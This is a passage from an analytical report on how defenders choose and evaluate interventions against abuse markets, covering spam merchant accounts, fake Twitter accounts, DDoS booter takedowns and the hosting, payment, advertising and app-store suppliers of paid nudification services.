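The quoted fee can also be a poor guide to the real cost. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. If both charged 25 cents an attempt without refunds, a working account would cost about $1.19 from the first seller and less than 28 cents from the second. Much of the difference arose because platforms have learned to recognise virtual phone numbers, whereas physical SIM cards look like those of ordinary customers.

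COTSI's *Methodology* explains that the index's average price gives more weight to sellers with more phone numbers in stock. If one seller lists 900 numbers at 10 cents each and another lists 100 at $1 each, the index records 19 cents. This prevents a small, expensive seller from distorting the average, but stock doesn't measure sales, because a seller can list thousands of numbers that nobody buys.

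Even an accurate price only shows what one more account costs today. To learn what buyers would pay if a large supplier closed and they all had to look elsewhere at once, a defender has to watch an actual loss of supply. A Russian law against registering accounts for other people caused one in 2025. By September the sellers had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, but they kept selling numbers from other countries, and some sellers still did so from Russia.

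## Acting on the finding and checking what happened

In 2011, *Click Trajectories* identified spam sellers' merchant accounts as their weak point. By the end of that year, companies whose products the sellers were counterfeiting had begun a campaign against those accounts. Twitter later tried to wipe out a stock of fake accounts, and police in several countries seized the websites of sellers of online attacks. Researchers recorded what happened in each case.

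### Closing the sellers' merchant accounts

New payment rules helped the campaign. In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk merchants, raised its fines and required banks that signed up new high-risk merchants to have $100 million in equity capital. Brand owners and payment companies had also agreed on a quicker complaints procedure, in talks that involved the White House.

An investigator for a brand owner would order one of the brand's products from a suspect shop and send the evidence to the card network. The network would identify the shop's acquiring bank and tell it to deal with the shop or face fines.

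In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 sellers of counterfeit software for two years. They attempted 676 orders, and 429 payments went through. For about 170 complaints, brand owners and payment companies also told them which account was targeted and when.

In all but a few cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. One of the slower cases involved PharmCash, a medium-sized pharmacy programme with accounts at banks in Mauritius and Georgia. Both accounts fell out of use within two months of complaints in November 2011. PharmCash opened a new account at each bank, lost those after further complaints, and then opened two more at banks in China.

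Sellers also abandon accounts for other reasons, so McCoy and colleagues compared 48 accounts that had received complaints with 185 that had not. The table shows what happened to the researchers' next order from the same programme after each account went out of use.

| Next order | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
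|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Paid through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further successful order | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Programmes were much more likely to change banks after a complaint. But pharmacies were no more likely to stop taking payments, and the software figures come from only 16 accounts. The last row is also ambiguous, because a shop that refused the researchers' card might have lost its bank or recognised a test buyer.

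Changing banks was still expensive. McCoy and colleagues thought a programme forced out of its bank could often lose more than $1 million in withheld takings. An investigator could start the process with a purchase of a few tens of dollars.

The software campaign did more damage because one large manufacturer complained about every counterfeit software programme and pursued each new account the programmes opened. In late November 2011, a programme called OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Someone wrote on a Russian-language forum that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" ("OEM" was the trade's name for counterfeit software). A week later, someone posted that all the programmes had closed.

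That was an exaggeration, since some of the researchers' later orders still went through. Two programmes kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products and selling counterfeits of other brands. Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it, and the other owners had not joined the campaign. A Latvian bank that had served several software sellers also collapsed around the same time, so some of those sellers would have needed a new bank anyway.

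The campaign against the pharmacies, which were more numerous and more profitable, was less thorough. Even so, in March 2012 one affiliate complained of "a mass of declines, cancels and pendings" at most programmes and wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

Complaints depended on test purchases, so the programmes tried to stop investigators from completing them. Fourteen pharmacy programmes phoned the researchers to confirm an order. Others asked for a scan of a driving licence or bank card, and one began asking for a prescription after its operator complained on a forum about test purchases. Some shops rejected cards from particular issuers, so the researchers had to work with several card companies.

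These checks also drove away real customers. After one programme began requiring photo identification from new buyers, an affiliate reported that only about 10 per cent of orders were being completed. Other programmes disguised the type of business behind their payments. That broke the card network's rules whatever the shop sold, so a bank could close the account without a complaint from a brand owner. Some tried PayPal, Bitcoin or money transfers instead, reportedly without success.

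*Priceless* is good evidence that banks were a chokepoint, at least for software sellers under constant pressure. But it measures whether the programmes could take card payments, not their total sales or the amount of spam, and it follows them for less than a year after the complaints began.

### Suspending the stock of fake Twitter accounts

Twitter let Thomas, McCoy and colleagues buy fake accounts on its service and see how the sellers had registered each one. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), they bought about 120,000 accounts from 27 sellers over ten months. The median price was 4 cents, and sellers delivered 70 per cent of the orders within a day.

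The sellers registered accounts with software, which left traces. The names followed fixed patterns, the software skipped things that new users normally do, and one seller's program completed the registration form within a second. Thomas and colleagues built a detector from these traces and ran it on every account registered in the previous year, and it picked out several million. In a typical month, the 27 sellers registered 10 to 20 per cent of the accounts that Twitter later suspended for spam.

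Twitter suspended the accounts in stages, starting with batches of ten thousand, so that it could stop if too many people appealed. Only 0.08 per cent of the account holders did, and Twitter judged 93 per cent of those appeals to be fraudulent. By that count, fewer than 60 in every million suspended accounts belonged to genuine users who appealed, although others may have been wrongly suspended and never appealed.

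The researchers then bought 14,067 accounts from the ten sellers they believed had the largest stocks. Twitter had already suspended 90 per cent of them. One seller explained that "all of the stock got suspended" and that every other seller had the same problem. Another posted a notice that it had temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Two weeks later the researchers bought 6,879 more, of which 54 per cent were already suspended.

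The sellers didn't noticeably raise their prices or take longer to deliver. But their list prices, like the fees for verifying accounts, were a poor guide to the real cost. At 4 cents an account, a customer who got no replacements would pay 40 cents for each usable account when 10 per cent worked, and just under 9 cents when 46 per cent did. The real price had risen about tenfold, then fallen most of the way back within a fortnight.

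The recovery was quick because Twitter had destroyed the sellers' stock of accounts but not their means of making more. Sellers typically held an account for a month before selling it, so they had many unsold accounts when Twitter acted. But they still had their registration software, thousands of internet addresses and a supply of cheap email accounts.

Thomas and colleagues also designed the detector to search old registrations, which the sellers could no longer change. They did not expect it to stay accurate once sellers could adapt. They claimed to have caught 95 per cent of the sellers' accounts, but they calculated that figure from the same purchases they had used to build the detector, so it is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch accounts registered with newer software.

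The researchers concluded that Twitter needed to detect fake accounts during registration and make each one more expensive to create. Accounts with a confirmed email address already cost $47 per thousand on average, compared with $30 for those without. Twitter began working to add the detector to its permanent defences, but the study ended before anyone could measure the result. Two observations, a fortnight apart, are too few to show whether the market would have recovered completely.

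Google (2015) studied how sellers register Google accounts in bulk and reported a different result. It said that acting on this value chain had raised the accounts' black-market price by 30 to 40 per cent. The increase suggests that sellers found the accounts harder to produce, an effect that the Twitter purge did not achieve for long. However, we cannot tell from the price how many accounts people bought, or whether spammers paid more or moved to another company's service.

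### Services that sell online attacks

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many computers flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks to people with little technical skill, often for $10 to $20 a month. Customers use the attacks to disconnect opponents from online games or disrupt school exams, for example. Researchers can record the attacks directly, so they can better test whether an intervention against booters reduced the abuse.

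In an early intervention, PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, and operators began to accept Bitcoin instead. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, summarises two studies of what followed. In 2016, Karami, Park and McCoy found that the operators' revenue fell despite the switch. A year later, Brunt and colleagues found that only 11 per cent of the customers who had paid vDOS, a large booter, through PayPal went on to pay it in Bitcoin.

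Operators could therefore replace PayPal more easily than they could persuade their customers to use the replacement. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, likewise concluded that payment pressure could restrict operators' activities and make accepting money riskier. But vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators, and some of the customers it lost may have gone to another booter. Neither result alone shows that attacks decreased.

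### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Collier and colleagues used an interrupted time series to test whether police action reduced attacks. This method estimates what would have happened without an event, based on a long run of regular measurements, and compares that estimate with what happened.

The researchers counted a common type of attack in which the attacker sends small requests to badly configured machines and gives the victim's address as the return address, so the machines send much larger replies to the victim. To find out who was attacked and when, the researchers used records from decoy machines that looked suitable for such attacks.

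A simple before-and-after comparison of these counts would mislead, because attacks were growing by about 1 per cent a week and varied with school holidays. The researchers used a regression suited to counts that fluctuate widely. In simplified form:

log(expected weekly attacks) = *a* + *bt* + *s* + *dI*

Here *a* is the starting level, *b* is the weekly growth, *t* is the number of weeks since the start and *s* adjusts for the time of year. *I* is 1 in the weeks when the event is assumed to have had an effect and 0 otherwise, so *d* measures that effect. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests. The estimate of *d* for the following ten weeks was −0.393. Since *e*<sup>−0.393</sup> is about 0.68, there were 32 per cent fewer attacks than expected, with a 95 per cent range of 27 to 37 per cent.

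Collier and colleagues found five significant falls between June 2016 and April 2019:

| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016: a large hacking forum closes its booter section | −30% | 13 weeks |
| December 2017: sentencing in the vDOS case | −24% | 3 weeks |
| April 2018: police seize Webstresser, a leading booter | −21% | 3 weeks |
| October 2018: sentencing of an author of the Mirai botnet | −40% | 8 weeks |
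| December 2018: the FBI's seizures and arrests | −32% | 10 weeks |

These figures deserve some caution because the researchers first looked for periods when attacks had dropped and then matched them to events in the news. Attack counts are noisy, so some drops happen by chance, and when there are many police announcements, one will often fall close to such a drop. The largest drop in the table follows a single court sentence, which is unlikely to have been the only cause. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that other things were happening at the time and conclude that sentencing has no consistent effect.

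Differences between countries make some of the other results more convincing. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States, Germany and Poland but did not change significantly in Russia. In the Netherlands they more than doubled for four weeks, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

The clearest comparison comes from an advertising campaign by Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA). From late December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA paid for Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets rose throughout 2017 but stopped rising during the campaign. In the United States, where the adverts did not run, attacks rose faster than before.

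The United States is the control here, a similar group that the intervention did not reach. Where no single country or service is similar enough, researchers can combine several into what is called a synthetic control. The British adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, but attacks began to rise again within months of the campaign's end. Similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed short-term results.

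### One operation, two outcome measures

The FBI's seizure of booter websites in December 2018 can look like a success or a failure, depending on what is measured. *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), published by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a second study of the seizures. One booter had already registered a spare domain, which was among the world's million most popular websites within three days of the seizure. The researchers concluded that seizing the websites did not help victims, because the machines that reflected the attacks were probably still available.

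That study examined 122 days of network traffic. According to Collier and colleagues, it also found a fall in attacks, but a smaller one, possibly because the period was too short to adjust for seasonal changes. A booter's return shows that its operator recovered, but the number of attacks can stay low for weeks if customers don't find the new address or are afraid to use it.

Attack counts can also miss activity if attackers change technique. From March 2019, the decoys recorded little growth, but the totals that booters displayed on their websites kept rising. Collier and colleagues believe operators were moving to attacks sent directly from botnets, which the decoys could not detect. Anyone relying on the decoys alone would have mistaken this change for a lasting decline.

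### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

Police tried again on a larger scale on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Police seized another 13 domains on 5 May 2023. The NCA also ran fake booters, which warned anyone who tried to register. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the results in *Assessing the Aftermath* and judged the operation's effect on attacks to be short-lived, although some of them had helped to prepare it.

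Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters hit in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. The operators had become faster at setting up a replacement domain.

Customers were harder to replace. Before the first seizures, the sites together received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, but their replacements received about 5,000. The other 23 booters did not return. Two of their operators openly gave up, advertising their domains and source code or looking for freelance work.

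Vu and colleagues compared four sets of records to see whether attacks had fallen too. Two came from networks of decoy machines, one from the security company NETSCOUT, and one from the totals that booters publish. The table gives weekly attacks before and after the first wave. The last two columns, calculated from the study's regression results, compare that wave with Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures.

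| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | Estimated effect, first wave | Estimated effect, Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| NETSCOUT, attack types common among booters | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

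All four records show a significant fall in attacks after the seizures, so an error in any one of them is unlikely to explain it. But in two of them, attacks fell by about as much the previous Christmas, when there were no seizures. Vu and colleagues still think the operation probably contributed, because all four records agreed only in 2022. They treat the measured fall as an upper limit on the operation's effect.

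Whatever the cause, attacks recovered within about six weeks. The second wave had no detectable effect in any of the four records.

### Telling displacement from decline

After the first wave, fewer people visited the seized booters and their replacements, but attack numbers recovered. A defender who watched only those sites would have reported a lasting fall of 80 to 90 per cent. To tell displacement from decline, an investigator has to measure total abuse as well as activity at the target, then look at where any remaining activity takes place.

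For booters, the published totals provide some of this information. The two largest, responsible for more than half of the attacks booters reported, survived both waves and stayed about the same size. Most of the recovery came from small new booters. In 2018, by contrast, the FBI closed two of the three leading booters, and the third ended up with about 60 per cent of the market. Collier and colleagues pointed out that this left the market more exposed to another seizure.

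The seizure notices give some evidence about customers. When people tried to visit a seized site, their browsers loaded a page run by the researchers, which logged their internet addresses. About a quarter of the addresses were logged at more than one seized site, which means many customers already knew where else to look. Some may also have gone to sites the police had missed, which the logs would not record.

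Much the same happened to Huione Guarantee, a Chinese-language marketplace on the messaging app Telegram where scammers could buy stolen data and money-laundering services. It held the buyer's payment until the seller delivered, which dealt with the cheating common in the early chat channels. Telegram banned its channels in May 2025 and the marketplace closed. Many of its sellers moved to Tudou Guarantee, a competing Telegram marketplace in which Huione already owned a stake, so the closure was a poor measure of how much the trade had shrunk.

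Police have continued to seize booters. An operation coordinated from Poland led to four arrests and the seizure of nine domains, according to CIBERIA's *Takedown of a DDoS-as-a-Service Operation*. Spider Cyber Team Labs' *Operation PowerOFF 2026* (2026) describes the seizure of 53 more domains in April 2026 as the most significant blow to the trade in a decade. As evidence, it cites the number of domains and the more than 3 million user accounts in the databases that investigators obtained. Those figures show the size of the operation but not how many attacks followed it.

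Repeated seizures may still be worthwhile if the aim is more modest. Vu and colleagues found that people on a large hacking forum had become more worried about arrest and less likely to describe booters as legal. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a summary of the study on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that it would be a win if booters became niche services for committed criminals instead of easy tools for teenagers. That is a reasonable goal, but showing that police had achieved it would require evidence about who still buys attacks.

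### A checklist for judging a claim of success

1. **What counted as success before the action began?** If nobody set a goal in advance, it is easy to pick whichever figure improved.
2. **Does the figure measure harm?** Closed accounts and seized domains show that the defenders were busy. Attacks, victims or completed sales are closer to what matters.
3. **What would have happened anyway?** Look for an adjustment for trend and season, the same period in another year, or a similar group that the action did not reach.
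4. **Which came first, the event or the fall?** An analyst who starts with a drop in the data and then searches for a cause will usually find one.
5. **Do independent records agree?** They should come from different sources and cover more than one technique.
6. **Did the total fall?** Check competitors, new names, other countries and other methods before calling a fall at the target a decline.
7. **Was the follow-up long enough?** It should outlast the operators' stock and the time they need to find a new supplier, and include at least one measurement after that.
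8. **Could the operators have hidden from the people measuring them?** A refused test purchase, for example, may mean that the shop has become more careful.
9. **Who else paid for it?** Count the genuine users who lost accounts, the lawful sellers who lost payments and anyone who suffered retaliation.

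## Applying the method to paid nudification services

Paid nudification services are the closest counterpart to the spam shops. Researchers have shown which companies the operators of these services rely on, but have measured much less of what a defender needs to choose which of those companies to target.

### What the services sell

Gibson and colleagues found 24 websites through campaign groups' lists and published rankings, but four had gone offline by July 2024, when the team collected its data. The remaining 20 all charged money. Eight offered a free nudified image, but blurred it or put a large watermark across it until the customer paid. On 19 sites, an image at the cheapest paid tier cost between 6 cents and $1, and the average was 31 cents. On the other site, a person did the work with AI tools and charged $20.

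Human sellers also use ordinary marketplaces, such as the freelance site where an earlier study counted 593 offers of AI-made sexual content. Defenders can act against these offers more easily than against an independent website, because one company hosts them all and can remove them.

Little about the websites suggests that they serve people who want pictures of themselves. Nineteen of the 20 specialised in undressing women. Ten mentioned the consent of the person in the photograph, but three of those did so only in their terms of service, and none verified it. A host or payment company that drops such a site is therefore unlikely to harm many lawful users, if it has identified the site correctly.

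The five sites that sold other businesses access to their image-making software charged $20 to $299 a month. The most expensive package came with an account manager and a marketing plan. A newcomer can therefore open a nudification site without owning a model, much as a spammer could join an affiliate programme without owning any pills. Closing that site does little if the supplier can equip another for a few hundred dollars. The supplier would be a better target, but Gibson and colleagues could not tell how many sites each of the five supplied.

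ISD repeated the exercise on a larger scale in March 2026 and found 181 websites. SimilarWeb, a traffic-measurement company, estimates that the sites had a combined 40 million or so unique visitors a month, although this total may count the same person once for each site they visited. The list is also less uniform than the earlier one because it includes face-swapping tools and general image editors that lacked safeguards, as well as sites built for nudification.

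### Fewer operators than websites

The count of 181 websites overstates the number of businesses, because some operators run more than one site. The owners of 80 per cent of the domains had hidden their names in the registration records, so ISD looked for other signs of common ownership among 28 of the busier sites. It found at least 12 groups of domains with identical browser icons, and further groups that shared an internet address or a support email. One operator ran two similar sites and three promotional accounts on X, each aimed at an audience of a different gender or sexual orientation.

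A shared support address is good evidence of a single owner. A shared internet address is weaker evidence, because a hosting company may put many unrelated customers on the same one. A matching icon is also weaker, because it could come from a supplier that sells ready-made shops. The test purchases that linked 15 spam brands to ZedCash provided firmer evidence.

ISD also identified 14 companies behind the sites, registered in places including Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. One of the busiest services had registrations in England and Belize, and its terms of service specified Estonian law. One company collected the customers' money and another provided the service. An authority that reaches the payment company may therefore find little except a payment account, though closing it could still be worthwhile.

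### How customers arrive

The table shows how visitors reached the ten busiest sites on ISD's list between December 2025 and February 2026, again according to SimilarWeb.

| Route | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, for example by typing the address | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Links from other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
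| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

More than half of the visits were direct. Many of these visitors had probably been to the site before, although direct visits can also include clicks from private messages, which the website cannot trace. If most were returning customers, removing adverts would affect them only slowly. Search results and links from other websites accounted for another 41 per cent of visits. Some of those links came from articles ranking the "best" tools, including one on a site about crochet.

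Social media and display adverts together provided only about 6 per cent of visits, despite the attention they receive. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, nonetheless found more than 25,000 adverts for nudification tools on Meta's platforms in 2025. An advert may matter more than its share of visits suggests, because someone who first arrives through it may return directly many times. Working out its value would require sales records that show how each customer first found the site.

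### Many small promoters on Reddit

Some of this promotion is public. Medeiros and colleagues searched six Reddit communities devoted to sexual AI content for the names of 54 commercial nudification apps. Of 78,308 posts and comments between June and November 2025, 3,683 named at least one app. Only one of those 3,683 mentioned consent, while two-thirds contained a referral link, which rewards the poster when someone signs up through it.

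The links came from 1,021 users, who posted an average of 2.4 times each. The ten most active promoters posted about 34 times each, which together would make up roughly 14 per cent of the submissions with links. They attracted few replies, and none was among the ten promoters who attracted the most replies. In the pharmacy trade, by contrast, the top tenth of affiliates brought in at least three-quarters of each programme's revenue.

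PharmaLeaks measured revenue, while Medeiros and colleagues counted posts, so the contrast between them may not hold for sales. The pharmacy records had already shown that the volume of advertising was a poor guide to earnings. If the contrast does hold for sales, it matters a great deal to defenders. Removing a few affiliates could have damaged a pharmacy programme, but banning the ten busiest promoters on Reddit would leave most of the links in place.

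Five of the sites that Gibson and colleagues examined gave any user two or three free credits, worth less than a dollar at typical prices, for recruiting a customer. Eight offered selected affiliates a share of the revenue, which ranged from 25 to 50 per cent at the six that disclosed it. The people promoting these services on Reddit appear to be mainly users earning credits. A professional affiliate might instead run a website that ranks well in search results, as the pharmacy trade's highest earner apparently did. The services may therefore depend on a few large affiliates whom a study of Reddit would miss.

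Many promoters on Reddit advertise under one another's posts, so moderators could clear hundreds of links by removing a few threads, without identifying who posted them. One post in July 2025 drew more than 380 replies with referral links, and people were still adding to it in November. Some replies came so quickly one after another that Medeiros and colleagues suspected automated accounts. Across the ten posts with referral links that drew the most replies, about half of all replies linked to nudification apps.

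The services control the rewards. In October 2025, the provider of the most frequently mentioned app changed its terms so that it could end its reward schemes and remove users' credits. Mentions of the app then fell sharply, and most of the later ones were complaints about lost credits. Medeiros and colleagues take this as evidence that action by a provider can reduce promotion. That seems plausible, but the evidence comes from one app without a comparison group, and some users moved to other services. More than a quarter of the users who mentioned an app posted links to several, so they had other schemes to turn to.

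Promotion on X looks more centrally organised. ISD found 5,745 direct links to nudification sites there, and two sites accounted for 82 per cent of them. One of the leading sites used at least five coordinated accounts. Another tool appeared in more than 7,000 posts from 3,674 accounts, many of which posted identical messages at the same time. A defender on X would do better to look for the operator behind the accounts than to treat each account as an independent promoter.

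### From $36 million to $3.9 billion

No ledgers have leaked from nudification services, so their income is much less certain than that of the pharmacy programmes. For *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Mantzarlis (2025) and the investigator Santiago Lakatos reviewed 85 websites by hand and collected further data on them from outside services. They estimated that the websites might take in up to $36 million a year.

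At 31 cents an image, $36 million would pay for about 116 million images a year, or nearly 320,000 a day. The true number would be lower if subscribers left credits unused. The estimate is also an upper figure, so a defender checking whether a typical service could survive a loss should try much smaller values too.

A rough check is possible using one affiliate programme, which claims to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions, at rates of up to 40 per cent. If that is true, its affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales. However, the programme doesn't say over what period, and it has a reason to exaggerate because it uses the claim to recruit affiliates.

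In October 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, reported in *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* that 135 "nudify" apps in Apple's and Google's app stores had made $3.9 billion. That is more than a hundred times the estimate for websites, but the two figures do not measure the same thing.

The group set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, searched for 14 terms, including "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", and tested the first 15 apps for each. A popular general-purpose editor could therefore be listed if it did not refuse a request to undress someone, and all its revenue would count towards the total. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) reports that the category also included apps that could only add a bikini or lingerie. The group did not specify how many of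 the 135 could produce full nudity, and Apple disputed the label for some editing apps.

One of the general-purpose apps appears to be Grok. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), an opinion article by a campaigner, gives it as an example of the apps behind the $3.9 billion. People pay for Grok for many reasons, so most of its income cannot be treated as income from nudification. The $3.9 billion is the apps' revenue, of which Apple and Google keep a share, although Sherman describes it as revenue made by the two companies.

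The Tech Transparency Project's earlier totals support the view that a few very large apps dominate the new one. In January 2026, *Broken Promises* reported $117 million in revenue from 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. In April, *Dangerous by Design* put lifetime revenue at $122 million for about 38 apps, or roughly $3.2 million per app, compared with $29 million per app in October. Revenue per app is unlikely to have grown ninefold in six months, and a change in which apps the group counted is a much better explanation.

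The share of the $3.9 billion that came from nudification is unknown, so a defender cannot use the total to estimate how much an operator would lose if a store removed its app. If the share were 1 per cent, nudification would account for $39 million, about the same as the upper estimate for websites. At 10 per cent it would be $390 million. The comparison with websites is also rough, because the website estimate covers a year, while the app total appears to cover each app's whole life.

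Traffic figures also depend on which sites are counted. Indicator counted just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. ISD's ten busiest sites averaged about 54 million a month that winter. Some of the difference may be growth, but ISD also included general editing and face-swapping tools, which can attract far more visitors.

The October investigation is better evidence about access. Even with parental controls on, the test accounts could get 24 apps from Apple's store and 51 from Google's. The testers uploaded AI-generated pictures of invented women and bought some paid features with gift cards. Gibson and colleagues had ruled out this kind of test purchase. The testers made it without exposing a real person, though they still paid the operators. Apple or Google handles payments made through its app store, so investigators do not need to trace a bank, as in the spam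 research, to find a company that can stop them.

### Apps that show reviewers a harmless version

Some operators make their apps look harmless to anyone who checks. In November 2026, the magazine WIRED and the non-profit organisation AI Forensics exposed a network of more than 400 apps and web domains. *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026) describes how they were disguised as services such as pet portraits, language lessons and fitness tools. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the investigators traced them to Chinese developers and a single company in Hong Kong.

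Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains Posing as Pet Photo and Workout* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the mechanism. Each newly downloaded app contacted a server, which determined whether the app showed its harmless version or its explicit one. People who came through one of the network's adverts on Facebook or Instagram were apparently more likely to get the explicit version. A reviewer who downloaded the app straight from the store could therefore use it without seeing what customers saw.

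This kind of disguise can make a defence look more successful than it is. ISD easily found nudification apps in both stores in March 2026. It repeated the same searches in June, found none and concluded that both stores had acted against apps openly marketed for this purpose. That conclusion is fair, but ISD itself warned that keyword searches would miss tools with another stated purpose. The October investigation, which used broader search terms and tested what the apps could do, found 135 nudification apps.

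The disguise also affects how many apps a defender has to remove. Apple took down 19 apps after the investigation, but this may have little effect on an operator with dozens of others. Like the pharmacy programme that had several banks ready, such an operator already has replacements. Removing apps one by one is then no better than blocking spam domains. A store would have to find what the apps have in common, such as the server they contact or the company that receives the money, and act on all of them together.

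Listing a nudification app under "pet portrait" also hides it from customers, so the operator needs another way to tell them what it does. This network apparently used adverts on Meta's platforms. Advertising may therefore be a stronger chokepoint for disguised apps than its 2.7 per cent share of visits to the leading websites suggests. Meta said it had banned the operator in 2025, yet the apps were still in the stores more than ten months later. That weakens the case for relying on a ban alone, although it does not show how many customers the operator lost.

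### Cards, cryptocurrency and the companies in between

Payment was the weak point for spam, and nudification sites have prepared for pressure on it. Of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied, 17 accepted cryptocurrency in 2024, and five of those accepted nothing else. Eight sites accepted PayPal and seven accepted credit cards.

Four of the sites gave customers a further 10 to 20 per cent off if they paid in cryptocurrency. An operator who gives up as much as a fifth of a sale to avoid other payment methods presumably finds them expensive or unreliable. RX-Promotion, by comparison, spent about 13 per cent of its sales on payment processing. The discount also suggests that customers would otherwise pay in a more familiar way.

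ISD's newer figures are harder to interpret. Its software found the names or code of Square on 39 of the 181 sites, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20, but ISD did not confirm that any of them processed payments there. A search of the text may also overcount, because an image website might use "square" for the shape of a picture or "stripe" for the pattern of a dress. The software found cryptocurrency on only 24 sites, but this is not evidence that operators have gone back to cards. ISD considers the figure an undercount, because many payment services create a new address for each sale, which an automated scan cannot detect.

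Following the payment pages of 28 sites by hand showed that some offered what looked like an ordinary card payment but sent it through an intermediary that converted the money into cryptocurrency. The bank that receives the card payment may then see only a customer of the intermediary. One test purchase could identify the acquiring bank of a shop advertised by spam, but here it may lead to a company with many lawful customers, which would have to work out which payments were going to nudification sites.

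At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars, the messaging app Telegram's internal currency, which customers can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. One large site also recruited people to accept payments through their personal accounts and pass the money on. ISD found no evidence that the mainstream payment companies knew about any of this.

These arrangements make it harder to put pressure on payments, but they also make sites depend on new intermediaries. An intermediary that serves many sites could be a better chokepoint than any one site's bank. Nobody has established how many such intermediaries exist or how much of the trade each handles.

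There is also no obvious counterpart to the brand owners who kept reporting counterfeit sellers to the card network. The people whose photographs customers upload usually do not know which site made the image, and may not know that the image exists. A card network, a regulator or a support organisation would have to keep finding and reporting accounts.

### Ranking the suppliers with incomplete data

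The table applies the test for a chokepoint to five resources.

| Resource | Suppliers in use | Alternatives | Time to replace | Also unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | A few card networks; number of banks and intermediaries unknown | Cryptocurrency, in-app currency, personal accounts | No data | Share of sales paid by card |
| App stores | Apple and Google | Websites and chat bots | No data | Share of apps' income from nudification |
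| Advertising | Meta, X and others | Search results, links from articles, returning visitors | No data | Sales that each route produces |
| Sign-in | Google on 53 of 85 sites | Email registration, other sign-in companies | No data | Customers who would leave |
| Hosting and delivery | Cloudflare on 104 of 181 sites | Many other companies | No data; ISD expects it to be short | Cost of moving |

Spam researchers could estimate how long a seller needed to find another bank, but no comparable measurement exists for any of these five resources. The daily income of individual services is also too uncertain to estimate how much money a service would lose in a week without one of these resources. Any numerical ranking would therefore be guesswork, but the evidence is good enough to rule out some tempting but mistaken choices.

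The method is probably easiest to apply to hosting. Cloudflare helps deliver 58 per cent of the sites on ISD's list and protects them from attack, and Vercel serves a further 16 per cent. Both also serve many ordinary websites, so part of this concentration would appear in almost any sample. ISD points out that the sites' standard software lets operators move quickly. It recommends that several providers act together, because a site dropped by only one can go to another. The same applies to security certificates, which 88 per cent of the sites get from two free, automated services.

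Many sites also use the same sign-in provider, Google. Its sign-in appeared on 12 of the 20 sites in 2024, and Mantzarlis found it on 53 of 85 in 2025. Sites can replace it with email registration, which many already offer, and four of the original 20 let users start making images without any account. Withdrawing it might still annoy existing customers, who could lose access to credits they had bought. It would be reasonable for Google to withdraw it, but doing so is unlikely to close a site.

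App stores seem a stronger point of intervention in principle because most phone users rely on only two. An operator expelled from both loses its listings and often its payment system. But EconoTimes reports that by late September Apple had removed 25 of the apps found by the Tech Transparency Project, and Google six, and that the removed apps still worked on the test phones. Removal can therefore stop new downloads while leaving existing users with the tool, unless the store also ends payments within the app. The disguised network has spare apps, so its replacement time is close to zero.

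Card payments are probably the best target for defences against nudification websites, though for a different reason than in spam. A pharmacy programme that lost its bank could not sell until it found another. Most nudification sites already accept cryptocurrency, so they could keep selling the day they lost card payments, but they may permanently lose the customers who will not use cryptocurrency.

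Suppose a site takes $10,000 a day, including $7,000 by card. If only 11 per cent of its card customers switched to cryptocurrency, as happened when the booter vDOS lost PayPal, and they spent as much as before, its income would fall by 62 per cent, to $3,770 a day. If 60 per cent switched, its income would fall only to $7,200. This difference could decide whether the business survives, but no one has measured how many customers of nudification sites would switch. A site that already sells mainly for cryptocurrency would lose much less in either case.

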